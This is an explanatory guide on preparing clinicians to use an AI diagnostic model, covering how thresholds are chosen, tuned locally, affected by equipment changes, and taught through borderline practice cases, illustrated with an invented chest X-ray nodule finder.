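# Preparing clinicians to use an AI diagnostic model: learning its threshold before clinical use

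## What it means to learn a diagnostic model's threshold

A diagnostic model is a program that takes a medical image or a patient's record and returns a score, with higher scores indicating a greater likelihood of disease. The model flags every case that scores at or above a set threshold. Radiologists, pathologists, dermatologists and other clinicians then make the diagnosis, using the flag or its absence as one piece of evidence among several. To use that evidence well, they need some idea of where the threshold lies and how far a flag should change their opinion. Hospitals can teach both before the model affects any patient by letting clinicians practise on past cases with known outcomes.

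The examples here use an invented model that looks for nodules, small round spots in the lung, on chest X-rays. It gives each X-ray a score from 0 to 1, and its threshold is 0.30. An X-ray that scores 0.31 gets the same flag as one that scores 0.95, and an X-ray that scores 0.29 gets no flag.

### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Diagnostic models do not share a common scoring scale. *Detection of other pathologies when utilising computer-assisted digital solutions for TB screening* includes one commercial chest X-ray product with a recommended threshold of 15 on a scale from 0 to 100, and another with a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first product would flag a score one fifth of the way up its scale, but the equivalent score on the second would be well below the threshold. Clinicians whose hospital changes supplier therefore cannot apply the old threshold to the new product.

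Clinicians may not see a model's score at all. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* evaluated a product that a hospital used routinely. The product gives each finding a score from 1 to 100 and flags scores above 50. Even the researchers had no access to scores of 50 or less, so they could not tell a finding scored 49 from one scored 3.

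Two figures describe how a model performs at its threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. Together they make up the model's operating point. Calculating them requires knowing, independently of the model, which patients have the disease. The method used to establish this, such as a biopsy or a year of follow-up, is called the reference standard, or ground truth.

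Lowering a model's threshold catches at least as many people with the disease, but it also sends more healthy people for further testing. *Implementing AI-enabled chest X-ray for community-based integrated screening for tuberculosis* cites an example from rural northeast Nigeria. At a threshold of 0.50, a tuberculosis model caught 89.4% of people with confirmed disease at a specificity of 62.8%, and 435 people needed a molecular test. At a threshold of 0.30, specificity fell to 29.8% and the number of tests rose to 738.

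The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (1 minus specificity) for every possible threshold. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) describes the top right corner as the lowest threshold, at which the model flags everybody, and the bottom left corner as the highest, at which it flags nobody. The area under the curve is the chance that a random patient with the disease scores higher than a random patient without it, which is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1.0 for a perfect test. Each threshold corresponds to a single point on the curve, and the right one for a site depends on how many missed cases it can accept and how many flagged patients it can follow up.

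### What a flag is worth near the threshold

A clinician can't tell from sensitivity and specificity alone how likely it is that a patient with a flagged X-ray has the disease. That also depends on how likely the disease was before the X-ray. Habibzadeh gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer with 72% sensitivity and 93% specificity. If an 80-year-old man, whose prior chance of cancer he assumes to be 80%, tests positive, the chance that he has cancer is about 98%. For a 25-year-old with an assumed prior chance of 0.5%, it is less than 5%.

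Clinicians can do this updating in one step with the likelihood ratio. For a flag, the ratio is the share of diseased patients who are flagged divided by the share of healthy patients who are flagged, or sensitivity / (1 − specificity). Multiplying the odds of disease before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it.

Suppose the invented nodule finder has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. Its flag then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.10 = 9. If one patient in ten has a nodule, the prior odds are 1 to 9. A flag multiplies those odds by 9, making them even, so the chance of a nodule rises from 10% to 50%.

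That 50% is an average over all flagged cases, with scores from 0.30 to 1. Suppose that 4% of patients with a nodule and 3% of patients without one score between 0.30 and 0.35. The likelihood ratio in this band is 4/3, or about 1.33, so a score there raises the chance of a nodule only from 10% to about 13%. The table shows this calculation for 1,000 patients and adds a second hypothetical band, just below the threshold, that contains 3% of patients with a nodule and 4% of those without one.

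| Score | Patients with a nodule | Patients without | Chance of a nodule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag (0.30 or more) | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 0.35 or more | 86 | 63 | 58% |
| 0.30 to just under 0.35 | 4 | 27 | 13% |
| 0.25 to just under 0.30 | 3 | 36 | 8% |
| No flag (under 0.30) | 10 | 810 | 1% |

The chance of a nodule is 8% in cases just below the threshold and 13% in cases just above it. A clinician who sees only "flagged" or "not flagged", and knows only the average for each group, will think the chance jumps from 1% to 50%. She cannot tell a flagged case with a 13% chance of a nodule from one with a 58% chance unless she has some other way to recognise cases just above the threshold. This is the main reason to spend training time on borderline cases.

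The effect also occurs with established tests. In *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh (2019) use fasting blood sugar as a test for diabetes, with a cut-off of 98 mg/dL and assumed distributions for healthy and diabetic people. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 12, which raises a 10% prior probability to 57%. A reading of exactly 98 has a ratio of 2.68, which raises it to only about 23%, and readings between 93 and 98 have a ratio of 1.17, which barely changes it. On the ROC curve, the ratio for a positive result is the slope of the straight line from the bottom left corner to the operating point, while the ratio for a result exactly at the cut-off is the slope of the curve at that point. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh say the scientific literature has long confused the two, so it is understandable if busy clinicians do too.

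One remedy is to show on the screen when a prediction is borderline. A developer interviewed about chest X-ray software in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) wanted the system to state this clearly. If the system doesn't, clinicians have to learn what borderline cases look like.

"Borderline" can also describe a case on which qualified clinicians disagree, whether or not its score is near the threshold. A faint shadow that divides a panel of radiologists may score 0.80, and a nodule that all of them would report may score 0.31.

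### The clinician's own cut-off

Clinicians also have thresholds for calling an image positive. In *Deep learning for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis via chest radiography*, Kazemzadeh, Yu and colleagues (2021) fixed the threshold of a tuberculosis model at 0.45 and then compared the model with radiologists on 1,262 chest X-rays from four countries. The model reached 88% sensitivity and 79% specificity. Nine radiologists in India, where tuberculosis is common, had a median sensitivity of 74% and specificity of 86%, while five in the United States had medians of 84% and 71%. Both groups were close to the model's ROC curve and slightly below it, so they seem to have differed more in how much suspicion they needed before calling tuberculosis than in how well they could recognise it. At those rates, a typical India-based radiologist would call about 310 of the X-rays positive, the model about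 410, and a typical US-based radiologist about 485, so the model's threshold was looser than the first group's and stricter than the second's.

Individual readers vary more than groups do. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms, with sensitivities from 63% to 97% and specificities from 34% to 85%. Part of that spread is due to skill. The 21 who routinely read mammograms matched the other seven on sensitivity and had higher specificity (66% versus 56%), which a different cut-off alone could not produce. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that deals with decisions under uncertainty, measures a reader's ability to tell disease from health separately from the reader's criterion for calling a case diseased. In *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in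 Parotid Ultrasound*, Pillong, Walzer and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to six examiners who had classified 149 salivary-gland lesions and found that the examiners differed in both ability and criterion.

A clinician's personal cut-off also changes with the setting. The five experienced readers in *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* recalled between 18.5% and 34.0% of cases when free to choose how many to recall, compared with about 10% for first screenings in Australian practice. The researchers suspected that the laboratory setting raised the rates, because no real patient would have to come back and the readers may have expected more cancers than usual.

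Clinicians can easily misread a mismatch between their own cut-off and the model's. Suppose a radiologist calls only the nodules that the invented model would score at 0.50 or more. Flags between 0.30 and 0.50 look like mistakes to her, and she may decide the model is poor when it is only looser than she is. A colleague who is looser than the model may take a missing flag for an all-clear and drop spots he would otherwise have followed up. Both need to learn how readily the model calls a nodule compared with themselves, much as they would with a new colleague. Pathologists drew this comparison in *Hello AI* (Winter and Wilcox, 2019) when asked what they wanted to know about a model.

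### Two meanings of calibration

A model's probability calibration is how closely its predicted probabilities match how often disease occurs. According to *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, about seven in ten patients to whom a model assigns a 70% risk should go on to have the outcome. A good ROC curve does not guarantee this, because the curve depends only on how the model ranks patients and would not change if every score were halved. Two models can therefore have nearly identical curves and very different calibration, as *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models in heart surgery, illustrates. Researchers also check calibration much less often than ranking, according to systematic reviews cited in *Calibration*, a paper on prediction models.

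Clinician calibration means matching a clinician's expectations and use of a model to how the model performs. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong use "trust calibration" for a closely related idea, the fit between clinicians' trust in a system and its reliability.

A model can have good probability calibration without clinicians being calibrated to it, and vice versa. The invented nodule finder has poor probability calibration around its threshold, since only about 13% of patients who score between 0.30 and 0.35 have a nodule. A radiologist who reads 0.32 as a 32% chance overestimates the probability by a factor of more than two. A radiologist who has learned that 0.32 means "probably nothing, worth a second look" is well calibrated to the model despite its poor probability calibration. An engineer could fix the model's probabilities by rescaling the scores without teaching clinicians anything.

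### Mental models and reliance

The second radiologist has a good mental model of the program, meaning a working idea of what it does well, what it does badly and where its threshold lies. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) distinguish two boundaries that a mental model has to cover. The decision boundary is where the program's output switches from one answer to the other. The error boundary separates the cases it gets right from the cases it gets wrong. A radiologist could know that the nodule finder's threshold is 0.30 and still not know that it misses nodules behind the heart.

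People learn slowly, and in pieces, which cases a model gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues had online workers play a game in which a simulated assistant judged whether objects were defective. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgement and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. In one version, the assistant failed on every small circle. One worker first learned to distrust small red circles, lost money on small blue ones before learning to distrust those too, slipped again on a red one, and only then worked out the full rule. That rule was simple and feedback was immediate, whereas errors near a diagnostic threshold follow a less clear pattern, because cases that look alike to the clinician can fall on either side.

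A mental model matters because it affects behaviour. Researchers distinguish trust, which is an attitude towards a system, from reliance, which is what people do with its advice. Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, points out that people under time pressure may follow advice they say they distrust. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, as far as the clinician can tell. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Of the 22 experiments they reviewed, 20 tested novices, so much of this literature provides little direct evidence about specialists.

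*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* traces the vocabulary of trust and over-reliance to research on automation that predates medical AI. In that research, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse", and Lee and See argued that trust should follow a system's demonstrated capabilities. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output despite contrary evidence, comes from the same field.

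Wrong AI suggestions can mislead specialists too. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which encouraged the radiologists to trust the next 40, of which 12 were wrong.

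Dermatologists in another experiment relied too little on AI advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists judged 24 sets of skin-lesion images before and after seeing AI advice, which was right in 19 cases. They corrected a wrong first answer only 10% of the time when the advice was right, and kept a right first answer 85.6% of the time when the advice was wrong. Overall accuracy rose by about one percentage point. On a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), an answer counted as correct from 61 upwards for a malignant lesion and up to 40 for a benign one, so the scoring missed any shift towards correct advice that stopped short of those ranges. Still, the dermatologists left most of the available help unused. Most of the radiologists and developers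 whom Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed also thought too little trust was more common in practice than too much, though this was only their impression.

Near the threshold, a sensible decision can look like poor reliance in hindsight. A radiologist who dismisses the invented model's flags between 0.30 and 0.35 will be right 27 times in 31, and the other four will count as under-reliance. Judging her fairly requires many cases and a record of her decision on each.

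### The stages of a pre-deployment phase

Lee argues that the introduction of a model to its users should be a learning process with measurable results, since people can score well for a while just by copying its output. For a diagnostic threshold, the work before and around the start of clinical use falls into these stages:

1. Fix the threshold that the site will use.
2. Choose cases for teaching, and separate cases for testing.
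3. Establish the correct answer for each case.
4. Brief clinicians on what the model does and where it fails.
5. Let them practise on the teaching cases, with feedback.
6. Test them on the separate cases, without feedback.
7. Start clinical use, and repeat the training when the model or the threshold changes.

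## Setting and fixing the threshold at the site

A hospital has to settle the threshold before it teaches anyone, because moving it changes which borderline cases are flagged and how likely a flagged patient is to have the condition. Suppose radiologists learn the invented nodule finder at 0.30 and the hospital then raises the threshold to 0.35. Out of every 1,000 patients, 31 lose their flag, and the chance of a nodule in a flagged patient rises from 50% to 58%. That average changes only modestly, but the radiologists spent their training on exactly the kind of case that lost its flag.

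### From harms to a threshold

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. A false alarm costs a healthy patient a needless scan and some worry. A miss costs a patient with the disease whatever earlier treatment would have gained. If a patient's probability of disease is p, leaving the case unflagged does an average harm of p × (harm of a miss), and flagging it does an average harm of (1 − p) × (harm of a false alarm). The two are equal when

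p = harm of a false alarm / (harm of a false alarm + harm of a miss)

and above that probability, flagging does less harm than staying silent.

*Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) traces this rule to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer and repeats published figures for colorectal cancer. A healthy patient left alone counts as 0, a healthy patient put through a procedure as −1, a cancer found early as −11 and a missed cancer as −100. Missing a cancer is therefore 89 points worse than finding it early, and a false alarm is 1 point worse than leaving a healthy patient alone. The cut-off is 1/90, or about 1.1%.

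For the nodule finder, suppose the hospital judges a missed nodule to be nine times as harmful as a needless CT scan. The cut-off is then a 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, chance of a nodule. Patients who score just above 0.30 have a 13% chance of a nodule and those just below have an 8% chance, so the chance passes 10% at a score of about 0.30.

Net benefit, a measure that Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, applies the same ratio of harms to a whole set of cases:

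net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × p / (1 − p)

Here N is the number of patients and p is the cut-off probability. With a cut-off of 10%, p / (1 − p) is 1/9, so nine false alarms offset the benefit of finding one nodule. At a threshold of 0.30, the model finds 90 nodules in 1,000 patients and raises 90 false alarms, which gives 0.090 − 0.090/9 = 0.080. This is equivalent to finding 80 nodules with no false alarms. Flagging every patient gives 0.100 − 0.900/9 = 0, the same as flagging none.

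The table shows the same calculation for three thresholds and three views of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Net benefit is per 1,000 patients.

| Threshold | Nodules flagged | False alarms | Miss 4 times as bad | Miss 9 times as bad | Miss 19 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 93 | 126 | 61.5 | 79.0 | **86.4** |
| 0.30 | 90 | 90 | 67.5 | **80.0** | 85.3 |
| 0.35 | 86 | 63 | **70.3** | 79.0 | 82.7 |

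The best threshold depends on the ratio, even when the model and patients are the same. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* therefore rejects the idea that anyone can calculate the best threshold from predictions and outcomes alone. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* advises choosing the threshold before calculating net benefit, after talking to clinical experts and patient groups, and considering a range if one value won't suit everyone.

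The harms also depend on what the site does with a flag. If a flag only makes a radiologist look again, a false alarm wastes a few seconds. If it sends the patient straight to CT, a false alarm does much more harm because the patient has an unnecessary scan. A missing flag matters less where a radiologist reads every X-ray carefully. Two hospitals with the same model and similar patients can therefore reasonably choose different thresholds.

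### Defaults, indices and targets

The vendor's default threshold is the easiest choice, and some products offer no other. But the vendor set it using other patients, and often images from other machines. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries et al., 2023) tested a commercial model at its default threshold of 0.1117 on 55,916 past mammograms from a Scottish screening service. The model would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, compared with the 5.0% the service had recalled.

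Youden's index is the usual statistical method for choosing a threshold. It adds sensitivity to specificity, subtracts 1, and picks the threshold at which the result is highest. This implies a judgement about the relative harm of misses and false alarms, because the index values a percentage point of sensitivity and a point of specificity equally, although the point of specificity involves far more people when the disease is rare. In effect, it sets the cut-off probability equal to the prevalence of the disease. For the nodule finder, with one patient in ten affected, using the index means treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, which happens to be the ratio the hospital chose.

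In screening, the implied ratio is much larger. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) used the index to set a threshold on 22,673 Swiss mammograms that included 130 cancers. At that prevalence, the index weights a missed cancer about 173 times as heavily as a false alarm. The resulting threshold flagged 18.6% of the mammograms, while the service's radiologists had sent 6.3% to a consensus conference. A ratio of 173 might be defensible, but a site that uses the index should know that it is accepting such a ratio.

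A site can also choose a threshold based on how many patients it can recall. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* shows that meeting such a target can mean finding fewer cancers. The first human readers found 63.7% of cancers and recalled 2.7% of women. With its threshold set to match their specificity, the model also recalled 2.7% but found only 58.6% of cancers. To match their sensitivity, it had to recall 4.0%. Staff can check the recall rate within weeks because they don't need to wait to learn who had cancer, but for the same reason it doesn't measure how many cancers the model is missing.

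Tuning on local cases means running the model on the site's own past patients and working out what each possible threshold would have done. The hospital programme described in *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* shows the clinical team the number of alerts, the sensitivity and the share of alerts that are correct at several thresholds, and lets the team choose. It also uses the "number needed to alert", the number of alerts it takes to find one true case. For the nodule finder at 0.30, that number is two. Local tuning is the best method for a site that can manage it, because the team sees what a threshold would do before accepting it and can apply its own ratio of harms. But de Vries and colleagues expect that many screening centres couldn't do it alone, because they would struggle to gather enough data or would lack the technical expertise.

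### Choosing by the alerts a threshold causes

To tune a threshold locally for a rare finding, experts would have to read thousands of ordinary X-rays to collect enough positive ones. Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025) avoided most of that reading in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*. They measured sensitivity on 563 X-rays that six radiologists had read, chosen to include plenty of disease. Then, without needing any more expert readings, they ran the model on 15,786 routine X-rays, a year's worth from a university hospital in Munich, and counted how many it would flag at each threshold.

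Combining the two showed how many extra alerts each gain in sensitivity would bring. The researchers lowered the threshold until one more percentage point of sensitivity added more than one percentage point to the share of X-rays flagged. They did this separately for inpatients and outpatients, then checked the results on 200 X-rays from each group, read by another radiologist. In the table, sensitivity comes from those 400 X-rays, and the share flagged comes from the full routine set. Each cell gives the result at the developer's default threshold, followed by the result at the new one.

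| Finding and patients | Threshold | Sensitivity | X-rays flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion, outpatients | 0.145 → 0.009 | 46.8% → 87.2% | 10.6% → 44.0% |
| Pleural effusion, inpatients | 0.145 → 0.033 | 76.3% → 93.5% | 40.6% → 59.1% |
| Consolidation, outpatients | 0.185 → 0.044 | 53.2% → 97.9% | 18.2% → 69.9% |
| Consolidation, inpatients | 0.185 → 0.090 | 58.6% → 82.8% | 33.8% → 56.8% |
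| Nodules, outpatients | 0.089 → 0.022 | 81.3% → 93.8% | 26.9% → 65.4% |
| Nodules, inpatients | 0.089 → 0.186 | 90.9% → 90.9% | 38.7% → 22.0% |

The default threshold missed more than half of the outpatients' pleural effusions (fluid around the lung). For inpatients' nodules, the threshold went up instead, which removed over 40% of the alerts with no measured loss of sensitivity. But only about 11 patients had nodules, so the true sensitivity could easily have fallen. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the default was already about right for inpatients, and the outpatient sample had too few cases to show whether a lower threshold helped.

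Some of the new thresholds are too low for practical use. In outpatients, the threshold for consolidation (patches that suggest pneumonia) flags about three times as many X-rays as actually show it. Rudolph and colleagues present their rule as the upper limit of justifiable sensitivity, so a hospital would normally choose a less sensitive threshold. Their definition of disease also pushed the thresholds down, because they counted an X-ray as positive even if the reader had marked the finding as "unlikely".

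The 1%-for-1% rule is also close to Youden's index. Sensitivity and the share of patients flagged rise at the same rate only when lowering the threshold flags equal additional proportions of the sick and the healthy, which is where Youden's index peaks. The two methods would therefore agree on a single group of patients. They differ in this study because sensitivity came from one set of patients and the alert counts from others. The curve of sensitivity against alerts is more useful, because a department can pick any point on it that it finds acceptable.

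### Rules for a site-specific operating point

Google's researchers and their British partners had to choose thresholds for a mammography model that would act as the second of two readers. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested the model alone on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five screening services. The model found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Its specificity was 94.3%, compared with the reader's 95.2%. Both sensitivities look low because the count included cancers found up to 39 months later.

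Each service used the same model but had its own threshold. The researchers took older cases from that service, separate from the test cases, and chose the threshold with the highest sensitivity that the service could tolerate clinically and operationally.

They then ran the model at 12 sites belonging to two London services, on current patients but without letting its output affect anyone's care, a practice known as silent running. After about two weeks they reviewed the threshold. Nobody yet knew which women had cancer, so they used the recall rate as a stand-in, with two limits:

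- The model should recall no more than two percentage points above the first human reader.
- The predicted number of arbitrations, in which a panel settles the decision, should stay below 2.5 times the number with human readers only.

The second limit is stricter than it sounds, because arbitrations rose 2.4-fold at one centre when the model replaced the second reader (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*).

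The model was well over the recall limit at both services. At the first, it recalled 11.3% of women and the human reader recalled 3.8%. At the second, the model recalled 12.3% and the human reader 5.3%. After the researchers adjusted the thresholds, the model's rate fell to 6.7% at the first service, two points above the human reader's and so just at the limit. At the second, one adjustment was not enough, because the model's rate fell only to 10%, still more than five points above the human reader's.

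The model ranked mammograms as well in the live run as in the past cases, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98 in both when the researchers counted cancers in the same way. Its threshold was wrong for the new cases because the tuning cases were about eight years older and the services had since changed some of their machines. Kelly and colleagues also saw large swings from week to week, which make it hard to tell a lasting shift from a temporary one. They consider the best interval between updates an open question.

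A site should run the model silently and correct the threshold before building its teaching set. Readers who had studied the model's behaviour in the first fortnight would have learned a threshold that was about to change.

### When scores are not probabilities

The rule based on harms gives a probability, while the threshold is a score. The two would be the same number if the model were perfectly calibrated. If a hospital entered its 10% cut-off into the nodule finder as a threshold of 0.10, the software would flag many patients whose real chance of a nodule was far below 10%. To avoid this, the hospital can use local cases with known outcomes to find the score at which about 10% of patients have a nodule, and set the threshold there.

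A site without enough such cases may know that the scores are unreliable but not whether they are too high or too low. Rothblum and Yona propose choosing the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the benefit lost compared with using the threshold that turns out to be best.

A cut-off of 5% means that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose a patient has a predicted risk of 4%, and predictions can be wrong by up to 10 percentage points. The true risk is then between 0% and 14%, since it can't be negative. The harm from a wrong decision grows with the distance between the true risk and the cut-off. The true risk could be up to nine points above the cut-off, where not flagging would be wrong, but at most five points below it, where flagging would be wrong. Flagging is therefore safer, even though 4% is under the cut-off. If predictions could be wrong by only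 two points, the true risk would be between 2% and 6%, and not flagging would be safer.

Poor calibration justifies a lower threshold when misses are much worse than false alarms and the calibration error could be large. Rothblum and Yona tested this idea on predictions of complications after brain injury and found realistic situations in which the lower threshold did more good. Lowering the threshold is still a fallback, because it is better to measure the error when local outcome data exist.

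### The threshold a clinic already uses

Clinicians make these trade-offs every day without writing them down, and a site can estimate their implicit threshold from their decisions. In *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimated the threshold for giving hospital patients drugs that prevent blood clots. Guidelines recommend the drugs for patients at high risk but don't define high risk with a number. The researchers used a prediction model to calculate the risk for 47,889 patients at ten hospitals, then fitted a curve relating that risk to whether the patient got the drug. They took the doctors' implicit threshold to be 1.25%, the risk at which half of patients would get the drug.

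When the researchers asked 214 doctors directly, their median threshold for high risk was 5%. Fewer than 4% of patients would have met that threshold, yet 61% had received the drug. *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* cites earlier evidence of the same mismatch between the thresholds doctors give by intuition and the ones they act on. A committee that asks senior staff to name a model's threshold will therefore probably get a poor answer.

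The halfway point of 1.25% was close to the 1.0% from a cost-effectiveness analysis and the 0.9% from Youden's index, but the doctors did not treat it as a strict cutoff. Only 26% of patients had a risk above it, so at least 35% of all patients got the drug despite having a risk below it.

A radiology department could use the same method before it introduces the nodule finder. It would run the model on last year's X-rays and find the score at which radiologists had ordered a CT scan for half the patients. If that score were 0.45, well above the model's threshold of 0.30, the department could raise the threshold or explain the difference during training.

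### When the equipment changes

A threshold can stop working even if nobody changes the model. After the vendor's default did so badly in Scotland, de Vries and colleagues gave the vendor a sample of local cases, and the vendor calculated a new threshold of 0.2938. The recall rate then jumped, on different dates for different X-ray machines. The image files showed that the cause was a software upgrade to the machines, from version 1.7 to 1.8. The model recalled between 8.3% and 13.2% of women each month before the upgrade, and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards. The first human reader's accuracy hardly changed, so the clinicians would have had no reason to suspect that the images had changed.

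The vendor replaced the single threshold with two, 0.2712 for images from before the upgrade and 0.4319 for images from after it. With these thresholds, the model recalled 13.0% of women in the test cases and found 91.4% of the cancers that screening had detected. The first reader recalled 5.4% and found 86.1%. The model would now flag a mammogram that scored 0.35 if it came from before the upgrade, but not if it came from after. Clinicians who have learned how much weight to give a flag can adapt to this more easily than those who have memorised what a score of 0.35 means.

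Separate thresholds don't always solve the problem. The hospitals that Blum and colleagues studied used three kinds of mammography machine, and the best thresholds on the model's 100-point scale were 16 for Philips, 30 for GE and 37 for Siemens, compared with 23 for all three together. Using the three values cut the share of flagged mammograms from 18.6% to 12.7%. Sensitivity on the Philips machine rose from 65.7% to 77.1%, still well below the sensitivity on the other two. The model separated cancers from healthy breasts less well on Philips images, and changing the threshold can't fix that. The researchers suggest that a service might have to stop using the model on such a machine. The Philips group included only 35 cancers, and the researchers chose the thresholds on the same cases they used to test them, so the results would probably be somewhat worse in new patients.

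Vendors also update the models themselves. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that they do this regularly for mammography models. A new version can score the same image differently, so it needs the same check as a new machine.

### Models without a numeric threshold

Vision-language models take an image and a written question, and reply in words. A pathologist can ask one whether a slide shows a tumour and get a yes or no, without a score or a threshold to adjust. The model still has an operating point, and a site can find it only by testing the model on many cases with known answers.

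*DALPHIN* (Lems, Moonemans and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 300 pathology cases from six countries. The test was whether each case contained a neoplasm (an abnormal growth, benign or malignant), and 232 of the cases did. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, are general-purpose models from 2025 that their developers have since replaced. The third, PathChat+, was built for pathology.

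| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Neoplasms missed (of 232) | False alarms (of 68) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.7% | 50.0% | 3 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | 75.9% | 86.8% | 56 | 9 |
| PathChat+ | 97.8% | 85.3% | 5 | 10 |

Gemini classified far too many cases as neoplasms, and GPT-5 classified too few. Signal detection theory's usual measure of ability, d′, is about 2.2 for Gemini, 1.8 for GPT-5 and 3.1 for PathChat+. The two general models were fairly close in ability and differed mostly in how readily they classified a case as a neoplasm, while PathChat+ was better at distinguishing neoplasms from other cases. Pathologists also read 115 of the cases, on which specialists in the relevant field had a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 91.7%.

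The models showed the same tendencies when Lems and colleagues asked them how dangerous each growth was. GPT-5 called 33.5% of malignant growths benign, and Gemini called 19.6% of benign growths malignant. PathChat+ never answered "uncertain" or "in situ", the two categories between benign and malignant, so a pathologist who uses it can't tell from its answer that a case is borderline.

These figures would not carry over directly to a hospital, because the contributors chose cases with characteristic features and more than three-quarters of the cases contained a neoplasm. Even with 68 neoplasm-free cases, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's specificity ran from 37% to 62%, so a site that tries a model on a dozen slides will learn very little about which way it tends to err. The way questions are asked also affects the results, as PathChat+ did better on most measures of the neoplasm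 question when it answered a case's questions in sequence rather than separately. Fixing the threshold of a model like this therefore means fixing its version and the wording and order of the questions, then measuring its performance.

### What to record

Once the site has chosen a threshold, someone should write down what it is and what it depends on. The minimum is the model's version, the threshold, the site and the date. Because a scanner upgrade can matter as much as a new model, the record should also cover the machines and their software. The expected share of flagged cases gives staff something to compare with later. A change to the model, the machines or the patients calls for a new check of the threshold, and perhaps for retraining. For the invented nodule finder, the record might look like this:

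| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Nodule finder 2.1 |
| Threshold | 0.30; flag at or above |
| Site and patients | Main hospital, adult outpatients |
| X-ray machines | Rooms 1 and 2, software 4.0 |
| Date fixed | 1 December 2026 |
| Reason for the choice | Highest net benefit on local cases, counting a miss as nine false alarms |
| Expected performance | Sensitivity 90%, specificity 90%, 18% of X-rays flagged |
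| Person responsible | Head of chest radiology |

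## Choosing the teaching and test cases

Once a hospital has fixed its threshold, it can run the model on past cases and pick some for clinicians to practise on. Picking them at random would show clinicians few cases near the threshold. Out of 100 random X-rays, the invented nodule finder would score about three just above its threshold (from 0.30 to just under 0.35) and about four just below it (from 0.25 to just under 0.30). It would also make about ten errors, only one of them a missed nodule. The hospital therefore has to choose most of the cases deliberately and make sure that clinicians don't mistake the selection for an ordinary week's work.

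### What the teaching set needs

Pairs of X-rays that look alike but fall on opposite sides of the threshold show most directly where it lies. Suppose two patients have equally faint spots of the same size, and the nodule finder scores one X-ray 0.32 and the other 0.28, flagging only the first. A radiologist who works through 20 such pairs learns roughly how conspicuous a spot has to be before the model flags it. She also sees that whether the model flags a spot like this means little.

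To find the pairs, the hospital needs the scores of unflagged cases. Some products don't show these, so it may have to ask the vendor for them. There should be plenty of candidates. A hospital that takes 5,000 chest X-rays a year would have about 155 just above the nodule finder's threshold and 195 just below it.

Nodules should be about as rare in the pairs as they are in practice, where 13% of patients just above the threshold and 8% of those just below it have one. Adding more for their teaching value would mislead clinicians. If half the flagged cases in the pairs had nodules, for example, clinicians would learn that a flag near the threshold is right half the time. The hospital can avoid this by taking the flagged cases at random from the band just above the threshold, then choosing each partner for its appearance without checking whether it has a nodule. Twenty pairs are too few to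 teach the difference between 13% and 8%, but they can show that both are well below the 50% average across all flagged cases.

Clinicians also need clear cases on both sides of the threshold, or they may conclude that the model is unsure about everything. The clear negatives should cover a wide range of normal anatomy. Radiologists interviewed for *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* stressed the importance of finding a cancer among many normal appearances, and one said that academic training doesn't usually teach how to read normal cases.

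Borderline cases account for a minority of the model's errors. Per 1,000 X-rays, the nodule finder makes 100 errors, 30 with scores within 0.05 of the threshold. The other 70 are 63 false alarms that score 0.35 or more and seven nodules that score under 0.25. A radiologist who had studied only the pairs might trust any high score, even though 63 of the 149 X-rays that score 0.35 or more are false alarms. The teaching set therefore needs examples of the model's known kinds of error, such as missed nodules behind the heart and false alarms caused by nipple shadows.

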